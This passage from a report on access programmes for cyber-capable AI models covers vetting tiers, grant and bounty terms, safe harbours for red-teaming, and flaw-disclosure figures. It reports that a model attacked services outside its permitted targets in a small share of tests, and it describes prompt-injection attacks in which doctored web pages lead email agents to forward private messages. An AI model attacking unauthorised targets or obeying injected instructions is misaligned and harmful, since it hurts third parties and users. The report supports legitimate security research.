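A small firm without an accreditation or a credited flaw can still apply if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work. Two skilled testers who founded a company six months ago would have to wait, unless one of them finds a flaw for which the firm receives a CVE credit, which is evidence that Anthropic asks of an established firm. The rule makes sense, since a credited flaw is better evidence of skill than a year of trading. But a tester whose contracts forbid publication may have no credits, despite years of good work.

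A firm can also exceed the user limit by accident, because every administrator of an account in Anthropic's developer console counts as a user. A firm with 70 testers and six administrators would be over the limit of 75, and all of its workspaces would lose access until it removed somebody.

Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government. Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new approval for current models, so their place in it still depends partly on whom Anthropic chose to invite in April and June.

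Some uses are forbidden in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage. If a power company consented, a team with Specialized Access could use the model to look for a way into the company's control system, but not to make a transformer fail.

Google and Microsoft are partners in Glasswing and also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Their customers can use the verified tiers if Anthropic approves their application. In December, the programme was open on Amazon Bedrock only to organisations exempt from data retention, because Bedrock did not yet support the human review of safety warnings that Anthropic normally requires.

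### Where the prompt-injection laboratory would fit

The laboratory could apply to Anthropic through its university. Defense Access would help if a model refused to write doctored pages or to analyse the malware on a real doctored page. From 15 December 2026 the laboratory would have to stop using long-lived API keys, which are passwords for software, and its testing program would have to obtain a temporary credential each time. This is sensible protection for a permissive model, but two researchers who want to start 20,000 automated runs would have to do some extra engineering.

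Approval would not give the laboratory the unfiltered email agent it wants. Anthropic's programme adjusts safeguards against cyber misuse, and OpenAI's reduces refusals on security work. Neither company promises to remove a filter that protects its own agent from instructions from strangers. The laboratory could build its own email agent on an approved model and attack it, but would learn little about the commercial agent.

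The laboratory would find it harder to get access if it needed to develop exploits. Anthropic describes the evidence it wants from company red teams, testing firms and government teams, but an academic group that studies attacks fits none of these categories well. Anthropic might accept such a group anyway, but the group would have to guess what evidence to send.

### What the sums consist of

Most of the funding in these schemes is credit for the developer's own products rather than cash. The table separates the two as far as is possible from the announcements.

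| Commitment | Sum | Form | Intended recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April | Up to $100 million | Credits for Mythos Preview | Partners and other participants |
| Project Glasswing, April | $4 million | Cash donations | $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation, $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation |
| Defender Advantage Fund, August | $35 million | Claude credits | Open-source developers |
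| OpenAI's support for open source, total on its page in November | $17 million | API credits and "direct support", not broken down | Trail of Bits, Calif, software maintainers and others |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, September | $1 billion | Subsidised access, training and technical support | Essential services, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and maintainers |

The figure for the Defender Advantage Fund comes from ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). If Anthropic hands out both sets of credits in full, its cash donations will make up $4 million of the $139 million total, or about 3%. OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the product's main web page, lists the $17 million but doesn't specify whether it includes the $10 million in credits announced for grants in February.

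OpenAI acknowledges that a vulnerability report protects no one until people confirm the problem, test a patch and help users install it. Volunteers do much of that work, and model credits cannot pay them.

After the free credits run out, Glasswing participants pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens to use Mythos Preview. A scan of a program that used 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens would cost $375, so $100 million in credits would buy about 267,000 such scans. An equal split among the roughly 200 organisations that had joined by June would give each $500,000, or about 1,300 scans, but Anthropic has not published the actual shares. Once its credits ran out, an open-source project that wanted a scan every week would pay $19,500 a year. Many volunteers could not afford that, although it would be a small expense for JPMorganChase.

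To meet OpenAI's six-month target for the $1 billion, defenders would have to use an average of about $5.5 million a day. That pace is ambitious for organisations with few security staff. A water utility, for example, has to apply, arrange training, connect the tools and find time to act on the results. OpenAI is trying to help with a pilot that combines access and guided training for US public bodies and water systems. The risk is that larger or better-prepared organisations use the credits fastest, though OpenAI has said it will prioritise those with limited resources.

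OpenAI also sets the value of the $1 billion, since it decides the price of the product it is subsidising. It calls the support "credits" in one place and "subsidized access" in another. Defenders would need to spend nothing if credits covered the whole price, but would need to spend $1 billion of their own money to receive the full amount if a subsidy covered half. OpenAI does not specify on the application form how much of the price it will cover, and it warns there that expressing interest guarantees neither eligibility nor funding.

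### The case for restricting access

Developers restrict these models because they are dual use. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) notes that the company rates the model Critical for cyber risk. An attacker with the same model could use such exploits against any unpatched machine.

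Checking identities lets a developer distinguish defenders from criminals when their requests look the same. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people ask for the same exploit and ten of them are criminals. A filter that uses only the text of the request must help all of them or refuse all of them. If the developer checks identities and approves 800 of the honest users and two of the criminals, it helps about 81% of the defenders and refuses 80% of the criminals. Two criminals may still do a lot of damage, but this result is better than helping everyone or refusing everyone.

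Vetting also lets a developer hold users accountable, because the developer has a name for each account, can monitor for misuse and can withdraw access. A criminal can download an open-weight model without leaving a record of who they are.

Identity checks do much less to stop a model from attacking unauthorised targets on its own. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Cyber would attack a tempting service outside its permitted targets. The model did not attack in 99.93% of tests without safety instructions and in all tests with them. The first rate implies about seven violations per 10,000 tests, which checking the user's identity would not have prevented. OpenAI therefore recommends that approved users isolate their agents and keep people involved in high-risk work.

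The case for restricting access is weaker when attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model released in August 2026, on ExploitBench, the benchmark built from Chrome flaws. GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, so defenders had a lead of about four months on this measure.

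The gap between restricted and open models was also fairly small when Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, tested them on imitation corporate networks. OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model completed 81% of the tasks and an open model from DeepSeek 73%, averaged over two tests, according to the-geek.ru's Russian report *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3, while one with GPT-6 Sol cost $17 to $46. The head of Vals concluded that restrictions on closed models may be less effective than their developers hoped.

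Neither comparison makes the restrictions pointless, because both cover a limited set of tasks and the developers had stronger models than Mythos Preview by autumn. The value of the delay depends on how fast defenders can use it. A few months may be enough to repair a browser that updates itself, but not a control system that a factory can switch off only once a year.

### Who gets left out

Independent researchers have the most obvious complaint, because they often find serious flaws but can't apply for OpenAI's top tier or either of Anthropic's two higher tiers. Justicz used GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access to find a severe flaw that could have let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. He showed the model an old bug he had found in the same code and asked for others as bad or worse. The model produced a result in two hours, and the Debian Project, which maintains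 the code, fixed the flaw.

This example supports giving access to people without a security company behind them, because a hobbyist used it to make software safer. He used Blue, the lower tier, so it is not clear that he needed Red. But if a hobbyist can find such a flaw in two hours after showing a driving licence, so can a criminal with a clean record. Justicz later complained that OpenAI had weakened Blue. OpenAI's changing descriptions lend him some support, as it wrote in August that Blue removed the system's guardrails and in November that most existing safeguards still applied. The descriptions don't show whether the model he used became worse at finding flaws.

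Cost can exclude people too. Justicz spent about $5,000 of his own money on subscriptions and model use to find several exploits. Approval for Blue does not include credits, so a researcher with less money might pass every check and still be unable to afford the same work.

Researchers outside the United States face other limits. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers the legal environment in which an organisation operates, including the risk that a government could force the organisation to hand over access. The risk is real, but honest researchers in such countries can't remove it by providing better evidence. The US government also takes part in reviews for Anthropic's top tier, so a foreign power company may have to satisfy US officials before it can test its grid with the model.

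Both companies have tried to widen access abroad. By June OpenAI had partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions, and it intended to extend its $1 billion offer to partner countries. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and elsewhere. These efforts mostly reach governments and established organisations, so they do little for a freelance researcher in a country without an agreement.

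### Who decides who is a defender

Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because their decisions affect which security firms can offer the newest tools. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because those customers may use the capabilities for other purposes. OpenAI lists defence and law-enforcement organisations among the users of Daybreak. A contractor that protects an army's networks might therefore count as a defender to OpenAI but a risk to Anthropic. Both positions are reasonable, but the companies chose them rather than a public authority.

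Applicants also have little protection against mistakes. In the autumn, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue users it affected. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. Its support staff can't override a failed check or explain why it failed. A researcher who lost access while helping a maintainer fix a flaw would have had to finish the work with another model. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which helps if they know what their application lacked.

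In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing in the long term. Such a body could publish common criteria and hear appeals. It might also be slower, and a developer would still want to block an account it saw attacking a hospital. In December Anthropic still decided applications itself, with the US government involved only in the top tier.

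A related worry is that security companies depend commercially on model developers. Companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the launch of Glasswing, while their smaller rivals had to wait. A firm that builds its service on one of these models also depends on the developer's timetable. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027 and has told customers to move to another model before then. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a firm sells, and a firm that serves customers without that approval can lose all access.

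Companies with an interest in open models propose them as the remedy. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly on the grounds that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. All three were also partners in Glasswing, so they had access to a restricted model while arguing for open ones. An open model protects a security firm from suddenly losing its tools, but it protects criminals in the same way, and anyone can remove its safeguards.

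The developers reply that they are widening access as fast as they safely can. OpenAI has written that defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few" and says it wants to bring Daybreak to independent researchers, open-source maintainers and organisations of every size. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, Dianne Penn, its head of product for research, said the company was being deliberately conservative at launch and that this would affect some legitimate security work.

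Anthropic's record partly supports this reply. In June, CyberScoop reported that the company would not release Mythos-class models to the public because it lacked sufficient safeguards. Four months later, individuals with a paid plan and photo ID could apply to use one for defensive work. OpenAI's record is more mixed. It admitted many more organisations, but it closed Red applications to individuals and kept ordinary safeguards on its newest models for independent Blue users.

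### Access at the end of 2026

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the small number of initial customers to concern about misuse. Existing Red customers needed further approval to use the model, and could use it through the API only from approved internet addresses. OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers, which would still exclude individuals.

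Anthropic was opening its programme to more commercial uses. In October, approved security firms could apply to run the model on a customer's behalf and deliver a finished report or patch, but they could only express interest in selling a product built on it. By early December, they could also apply to offer defensive products in which the customer neither instructs the model nor sees its raw answers. Products that customers can instruct directly remained unavailable.

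## Contracts, legal protection and independence

Outside researchers who take a developer's money or test its products usually accept the developer's terms on who owns the work, who pays if something goes wrong and when the researcher may publish. People who test a product without an invitation have less protection and can lose their accounts.

### What a grant applicant agrees to

OpenAI's grant terms bind applicants as soon as they submit a proposal, even if OpenAI rejects it. The prompt-injection laboratory should therefore read the terms before applying.

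The laboratory keeps all the intellectual property in its proposal, and the terms give OpenAI no rights over the results. This ownership offers limited protection, because copyright covers the wording of a proposal but not the idea in it. Applicants must also acknowledge on the application form that OpenAI may develop or fund a similar or identical project. If OpenAI rejects the laboratory's proposal for a new way to filter email and later releases a similar filter, the laboratory will probably have no claim unless it holds a patent.

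OpenAI has a good reason for this clause, since some of the thousands of proposals it receives will resemble work its staff have already begun, and those applicants could otherwise accuse it of theft. The laboratory can protect its academic credit by publishing a short paper on the idea before it applies. A university that wants a patent should file for it before either step, because in some countries publishing an idea, or sending it to somebody with no duty of secrecy, can rule out a patent.

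Applicants must not send anything confidential, so the laboratory has to leave its working attacks out of the proposal. Reviewers then have to take its pilot result on trust, which may favour teams they already know.

Applicants also promise to cover OpenAI's costs if anyone claims that their submission or participation in the programme infringed that person's rights. Suppose the laboratory copies newspaper articles to make some of its doctored pages, and the newspaper sues OpenAI. If OpenAI spends $60,000 on lawyers before the newspaper drops the case, a laboratory with a $10,000 grant could owe the full $60,000, six times what it received, because the promise covers alleged as well as proven infringement. OpenAI sets no upper limit on what an applicant may owe, but it limits its own liability for direct damages to the amount of the grant or $50, whichever is greater.

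The laboratory can avoid most of this risk by writing the pages itself. Its university's lawyers may still object to an unlimited promise, and researchers who submit the form without consulting the lawyers may be making the promise personally.

The duty to disclose outside funding is a smaller drawback. A grant from Anthropic would not disqualify the laboratory under the terms, but OpenAI would learn that a competitor was paying for related work. OpenAI does not have to tell the laboratory whether its own staff are studying the same problem.

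OpenAI may use the researchers' names, project title and website in its promotional materials, with a brief description of the project. OpenAI could therefore cite the laboratory as an example of its support for security research even if the laboratory found that OpenAI's agent was unsafe. The laboratory may mention that it won the award, but needs written approval to use OpenAI's name in any other way. Read literally, this would stop it from naming OpenAI in a paper about the agent's failures without approval. The clause appears under the heading "Publicity" and is probably about endorsements, but the laboratory should ask OpenAI to confirm in writing that it covers only those.

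OpenAI can end the agreement immediately if it decides that a project creates a risk of liability or harm for the company or anyone else. Every study of working attacks carries some risk of harm. If OpenAI stopped the project halfway through the 20,000 runs, the laboratory might have results for the undefended agent and one defence, but none for the other two defences. The terms include no appeal process and no rule about unused credits.

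The written terms also replace any earlier promises. If an OpenAI employee offers the laboratory an unfiltered agent by email, the laboratory should get a signed amendment before planning an experiment that depends on the agent. OpenAI, however, can change the terms by posting a new version on its website, and participants must check for changes themselves.

Nationals and residents of countries under a US embargo cannot take part, so even a laboratory in Germany would have a problem if one of its doctoral students were Iranian. Disputes go to courts in California, where a foreign university would soon spend more than $10,000.

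### Publishing the same result under different terms

If the laboratory finds a doctored page that makes OpenAI's email agent forward private messages, its freedom to publish the finding depends on the programme under which it did the work.

| Programme | Publication terms |
|---|---|
| Security grant | No approval clause, and OpenAI wants results shared as widely as possible |
| Red Teaming Network | Non-disclosure agreement, possibly for an indefinite period |
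| Safety Fellowship | OpenAI expects a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset |
| Security bounty | Details stay confidential until OpenAI authorises their release |
| Bio Bounty, for biological jailbreaks only | Non-disclosure agreement |

OpenAI says that members of its red-team network can still publish their other research, but it can be hard to prove which research is separate. If an academic laboratory tests an agent before release and finds a similar flaw in the public version six months later, OpenAI might suspect that the idea came from the confidential work. Dated notes on the laboratory's own experiments would help it in a dispute. A clause that exempts independent discoveries would be better, as would an end date for confidentiality, since there are fewer reasons to keep academics silent once the product is public and the flaw is fixed.

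The fellowship conflicts less with publication because OpenAI keeps fellows out of its internal systems, so they are less likely to learn secrets that would delay a paper. But being required to produce a paper does not give a fellow the right to publish it. A fellow should check before starting whether OpenAI may review the paper, and for how long.

In the November 2025 version of its security bounty rules, OpenAI aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of receiving a report, which is weaker than a 90-day deadline. If an OpenAI agent still leaked messages on day 91 and OpenAI had not given permission, researchers could not publish a warning to users without breaking the rules and possibly losing the safe harbour that depends on following them.

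### Testing without an invitation

A researcher with an ordinary account can test an agent by building a doctored web page and asking the agent to read it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that leading developers' terms of service prohibited much of this work, including jailbreaks. A researcher who breaks the terms can lose the account or face a lawsuit for breach of contract.

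Account suspension is the more common risk. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing images, and gave no warning or justification. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. If the laboratory shares an account with colleagues, a suspension could also interrupt their unrelated work.

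This evidence comes from the researchers' own experience and informal conversations with colleagues. The researchers withheld most details to protect people's anonymity, and acknowledged that their sample left out people whom legal uncertainty had deterred from doing such research. The evidence shows that suspensions happened, but not how often, and some policies have changed since 2024.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Lawyers can disagree about whether this covers a person who uses a permitted account to make a model ignore its instructions. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act also prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright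 Office* reports the Copyright Office's view that this law does not apply to some common ways of testing AI. However, the office granted no exemption, and other testing methods may still be risky.

Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. A study of email theft looks like security research, but a study of an AI model's racist answers may not. The policy also applies only to prosecutors, so it does not stop a company from suing.

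Fear of a lawsuit can discourage research even when a lawsuit is unlikely. Longpre and colleagues take their main legal examples from older security research and from *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. A newspaper suing for copyright infringement is in a very different position from a university laboratory, but the example shows that a developer may describe adversarial prompting as hacking when it has a reason to.

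The laboratory can reduce its legal risk by attacking only its own agent, in its own account, with invented messages. If it sent a doctored page to a stranger's agent, it could obtain that person's mail. Even a broad promise of legal protection from the developer would not protect the laboratory from a claim by the stranger.

### Proposals for legal and technical protection

Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments, one of which is a *legal safe harbour*. A developer would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. It would treat their work as authorised under anti-hacking law and waive the terms of service that forbid it. If someone else took legal action against the researchers, the developer would make it known that they had acted in good faith.

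Under a *technical safe harbour*, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would offer a transparent appeal and restore any account it had suspended by mistake. It would also promise not to limit research on the grounds that the results might harm its interests.

In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, avoid harming users and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The laboratory would know from the start when it could publish, unlike a participant in OpenAI's bounty, who has to wait for permission.

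One objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that anyone who wanted protection would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules. This check works for a lawsuit, because a court has months to examine the evidence. It is harder to apply to account suspensions, because an automated monitor may have only minutes to determine whether an account sending thousands of attacks belongs to a laboratory.

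Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance, which would make it harder for a developer to favour friendly ones. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social-media data. The developer could trace each institution's use through separate API keys, and the institution would be responsible for any misuse. But a university that has to answer for every project may reject the ones most likely to cause trouble. The developer could also choose only compliant institutions, which the researchers recognise as a serious limit. As an alternative, they propose an appeals process with published criteria and outcomes, ideally with independent reviewers.

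In 2025 Longpre and researchers from Stanford, MIT and about a dozen other institutions extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, sets out their three recommendations:

- a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules for good-faith testing
- legal and technical safe harbours
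- a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports between companies and track whether developers had fixed the problems.

The centre matters because an attack that works on one model often works on others. If the laboratory's doctored page defeats OpenAI's agent, it may defeat Google's and Anthropic's too. A report to OpenAI alone would leave the other companies' users exposed.

### What companies and platforms had adopted by late 2026

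OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal. Its security bounty rules of November 2025 still covered research into model issues, although the bounty did not pay for them. Researchers had to follow the rest of the policy, including the ban on publishing vulnerability details without authorisation. The rules do not specify whether this ban applies to jailbreaks, so a researcher who wants to publish one cannot be sure of protection. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a safety bounty that paid for some reports of model issues.

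In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to make limited exceptions to restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties pursue claims against them. The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. If the laboratory attacked an email agent that a small company had built on Anthropic's model, that company's promise would not bind Anthropic.

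Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance addresses this weakness by advising companies to settle such questions with the researcher, to use established good practice if they disagree, and not to withdraw protection retroactively. A dispute could still end in court, but the company's opinion would not settle it.

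HackerOne applies its older safe harbour for security research to new programmes by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers have not necessarily adopted the AI protections. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found no major developer with comprehensive protections for outside evaluation.

Existing safe harbours also fit searches for individual vulnerabilities better than large experiments. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as quoted by CyberScoop, covers testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and researchers may do only what is needed to prove that it exists. One leaked message would prove that the email agent has a flaw, but the laboratory needs 20,000 runs to measure how often the attack works and which defence is best. Those runs may be more useful to science than a single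 vulnerability report, but they are harder to justify under the policy.

Work on shared reporting has moved more slowly. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems from developers, security bodies and AI incident databases. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Nine systems allowed public disclosure, but only three, including Anthropic's but not Google's or OpenAI's, let people report anonymously. A researcher who worries about losing an account therefore can't report anonymously to every developer. The survey found little evidence that developers published the reports they received or shared them with competitors.

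Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source system that can send one flaw report to several organisations. A reporter has to complete only six fields and can download the report without sending it to anyone. The system does not store reports by default, because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

FLARE-AI could save a lot of work, since Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations may take a day or more of filling in forms. When they released the system in July 2026, however, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had advised on the design, but the laboratory could not yet rely on it to warn every company whose agent was vulnerable.

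### Whether developer funding biases research

A developer can influence research without asking anyone to change a result. It can choose the topics, decide who gets access, refuse to renew support and delay publication. If it does these things in its own interest, the published research may make its products look safer than they are, even when every paper is honest.

In a hypothetical set of 100 possible studies of a developer's products, half would find serious flaws. The developer supports 40 of the 50 favourable studies but only 30 of the 50 critical ones, and three of the critical studies remain confidential. Of the 67 published studies, 27 report serious flaws, which is about 40% instead of half, even though no researcher has written anything false.

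The premise about **topics** is the best supported, because developers publish their priorities. For example, a study of whether companies should sell email agents at all would fit poorly with both OpenAI's 2026 grant round and the fellowship topics that The Next Web lists.

A funder's choice of topic does not determine the findings. OpenAI helped to fund the Santa Cruz study, whose results were largely unfavourable to language models. Public funders also set priorities and may have political interests, but they do not usually sell the product under study.

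Developers control access to their closed models, but there is less evidence that they favour friendly researchers. Citing informal discussions, Longpre and colleagues describe a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to join the company's programmes, and say that people without contacts may never hear back. Anthropic's employees can request exemptions for researchers they already work with, which is firmer evidence that contacts help but does not show that uncritical researchers are favoured.

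Fear of losing access may also change what people study. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers might choose milder attacks, or test text instead of images and tools, because they are unsure how a company will respond. This effect would be almost invisible in published work, which rarely mentions experiments that researchers decided not to run.

Social media platforms created a similar problem when they used their terms of service to restrict access. Researchers reported account suspensions, cease-and-desist letters and a general fear of liability. AI developers have more control in one respect, because outsiders can read many social media posts but cannot see other people's conversations with a chatbot.

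Evidence is weakest on whether developers refuse to renew grants because of unwelcome results. Developers are free to refuse a second grant, and a researcher whose salary depends on one has a reason to avoid offending them. Longpre and colleagues report suspended accounts but no such refusals. OpenAI does not publish its reasons for rejecting proposals, so an outsider could hardly detect such a case. A laboratory that lost its support after a critical paper would not know whether OpenAI disliked the result or preferred another project.

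Longpre and colleagues also point to auditing, where conflicts of interest are well known when auditors are not chosen independently. The comparison applies best to paid evaluators who hope for another contract, and less to a laboratory that receives one $10,000 award and has several other funders.

A developer can delay publication under a red-team confidentiality agreement or a bounty, but OpenAI's grant terms give the company no such power. Delay can protect the public, as when a company needs two months to repair an agent that leaks private mail. It becomes a problem when it has no fixed end, because the developer can then withhold findings for as long as it likes to protect its reputation and give security as the reason.

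Developers can reply that much of this research would be impossible without them. A university cannot test an unreleased model, or remove the filters from a commercial agent, unless the developer cooperates. ExploitBench, which was built by university researchers, needed Anthropic's help to get results for Claude Mythos Preview. Somewhat biased research may still be better than no outside research.

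This reply justifies asking developers for access, but not letting them also choose the researchers, fund their salaries and control publication. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the US National AI Research Resource, through which companies already provide credits to researchers, could help select institutions to approve access. A public funder could pay the laboratory's staff, while OpenAI supplied the agent for a fixed period and agreed to a publication date in advance. OpenAI could still insist on safe handling of dangerous findings, but researchers would not risk their salaries by reporting embarrassing results.

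Researchers who use open-weight models do not risk suspension, but the models can still come with conditions. Longpre and colleagues note that Meta could end a user's right to Llama 2 if the user relied on its outputs in an intellectual-property lawsuit. An open model is also no substitute for the commercial email agent that the laboratory wants to test.

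## How to tell whether a programme works

AI developers publish many figures about their programmes, but most describe what a company spent or what participants found. For most programmes, nobody has published figures that show whether anyone is safer as a result.

### Four things to count

An evaluator can separate four measures:

- *Inputs* are what the developer puts in, such as money, credits and staff time.
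- *Outputs* are what participants produce, such as papers and reports of flaws.
- *Outcomes* are changes in real systems, such as a repaired flaw or a stronger safeguard.
- *Additionality* is the part of the outputs and outcomes that the programme itself caused.

Suppose the prompt-injection laboratory receives $10,000 in credits (an input) and publishes a paper on a defence that works (an output). The email agent's developer adopts the defence, and the share of doctored pages that cause a leak falls from 6% to 1% (an outcome). If the developer had already planned to add the same defence two months later, the programme added two months of better protection (its additionality).

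Developers publish a good deal about inputs and much less about outcomes.

| Programme | Inputs | Outputs | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | OpenAI gives the size of the fund and a count of awards, but not their value | OpenAI names eight projects | No figures |
| Fellowships | Anthropic gives the stipend and computing budget | Anthropic gives the share of fellows who published | Anthropic gives the share it hired, which is not a security result |
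| Red-team networks | OpenAI gives almost nothing on pay or hours | System cards describe selected findings | OpenAI gives examples, such as the strengthened DALL-E filter |
| Bug bounties | Google and Microsoft give total payments | OpenAI's programme page counts rewarded flaws | Google gave the share of its early AI reports that led to a product change |
| Vetted access | OpenAI and Anthropic give the value of credits | Anthropic counts flaws found, and OpenAI gives examples | Anthropic counts patches |

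No developer appears to have published an estimate of additionality, meaning what a programme achieved beyond what would have happened anyway, for any of these programmes. No independent evaluator with access to the records appears to have made that comparison either.

The closest substitute is the work of Patrick Garrity at VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. He has followed Project Glasswing through public records since April 2026. That month, VulnCheck found 75 records in the public CVE catalogue that mentioned Anthropic. Forty credited Anthropic's researchers, and only one explicitly credited Glasswing, so outsiders could not separate the programme's results from Anthropic's ordinary research.

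Glasswing is still the best case to study, because Anthropic promised at launch to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws had been fixed. It published its first figures after 45 days.

### Glasswing's figures of May 2026

In Glasswing, partner companies search their own systems for flaws, and Anthropic searches open-source software. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six security firms, and occasionally Anthropic staff, then checked some of those 6,202.

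| Stage | Flaws | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 28.2% of the 6,202 |
| Found to be valid | 1,587 | 90.6% of those checked |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those checked |
| High or critical flaws disclosed to maintainers | 530 | |
| Patched | 75 | 14.2% of those disclosed |

The model was much better at finding real flaws than at rating them. Only 165 of the checked findings were false, but 493 were real but less serious than the model had estimated. The model put nearly a third of the valid flaws in the wrong severity class, which matters to a maintainer who has time to fix only the worst ones.

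The table has no rate for the 530 disclosed flaws because they are not a subset of the 1,094. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports, and Anthropic relied on the model's own severity rating for those. Anthropic had also confirmed 827 high or critical flaws that it had not yet reported.

Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and projected nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. The projection is reliable only if the 4,450 unchecked findings resemble the checked ones, and Anthropic did not explain how it chose which to check. Reviewers might have started with findings that came with a working demonstration, which are more likely to be real, or with a few projects in which the model did unusually well. If only 40% of the unchecked findings proved to be high or critical, the total would be about 2,870. The projection could also be too low, if reviewers began with the model's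 most dramatic claims and those were the most exaggerated.

A random sample would resolve most of this uncertainty. If Anthropic had the firms review 300 of the unchecked findings, chosen at random, it could estimate the confirmation rate for all the unchecked findings to within about six percentage points.

### Why a count of discoveries is a poor measure

Suppose a project's volunteers can repair 10 flaws a month. A model that reports 20 a month already exceeds their capacity, and if a better model reports 200, they still repair only 10. They may benefit from choosing the 10 worst flaws from a longer list, but only if the severity ratings are reliable. Meanwhile, the list of known, unrepaired flaws grows by 190 a month, and anyone who stole it would have a ready supply of targets.

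Anthropic also wrote in May that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws. Yet its headline number was the "more than ten thousand" high- or critical-severity flaws that it and its partners had found.

Repair goes faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also controls the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Companies that used Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning a firm's own code, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In open-source software, a report has to pass from Anthropic to a reviewer and then to a volunteer, who may be too busy to fix the flaw quickly.

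Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Most reports were still inside the 90 days that its policy normally allows before publication. It had probably missed some repairs that maintainers didn't announce. Its reports were also adding to the work of people who were already overloaded. The first reason can be tested against the later figures.

### What had changed by November

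In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) recorded the dashboard's totals for 22 May, which cover flaws of every severity. Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
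| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those disclosed | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Disclosed but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

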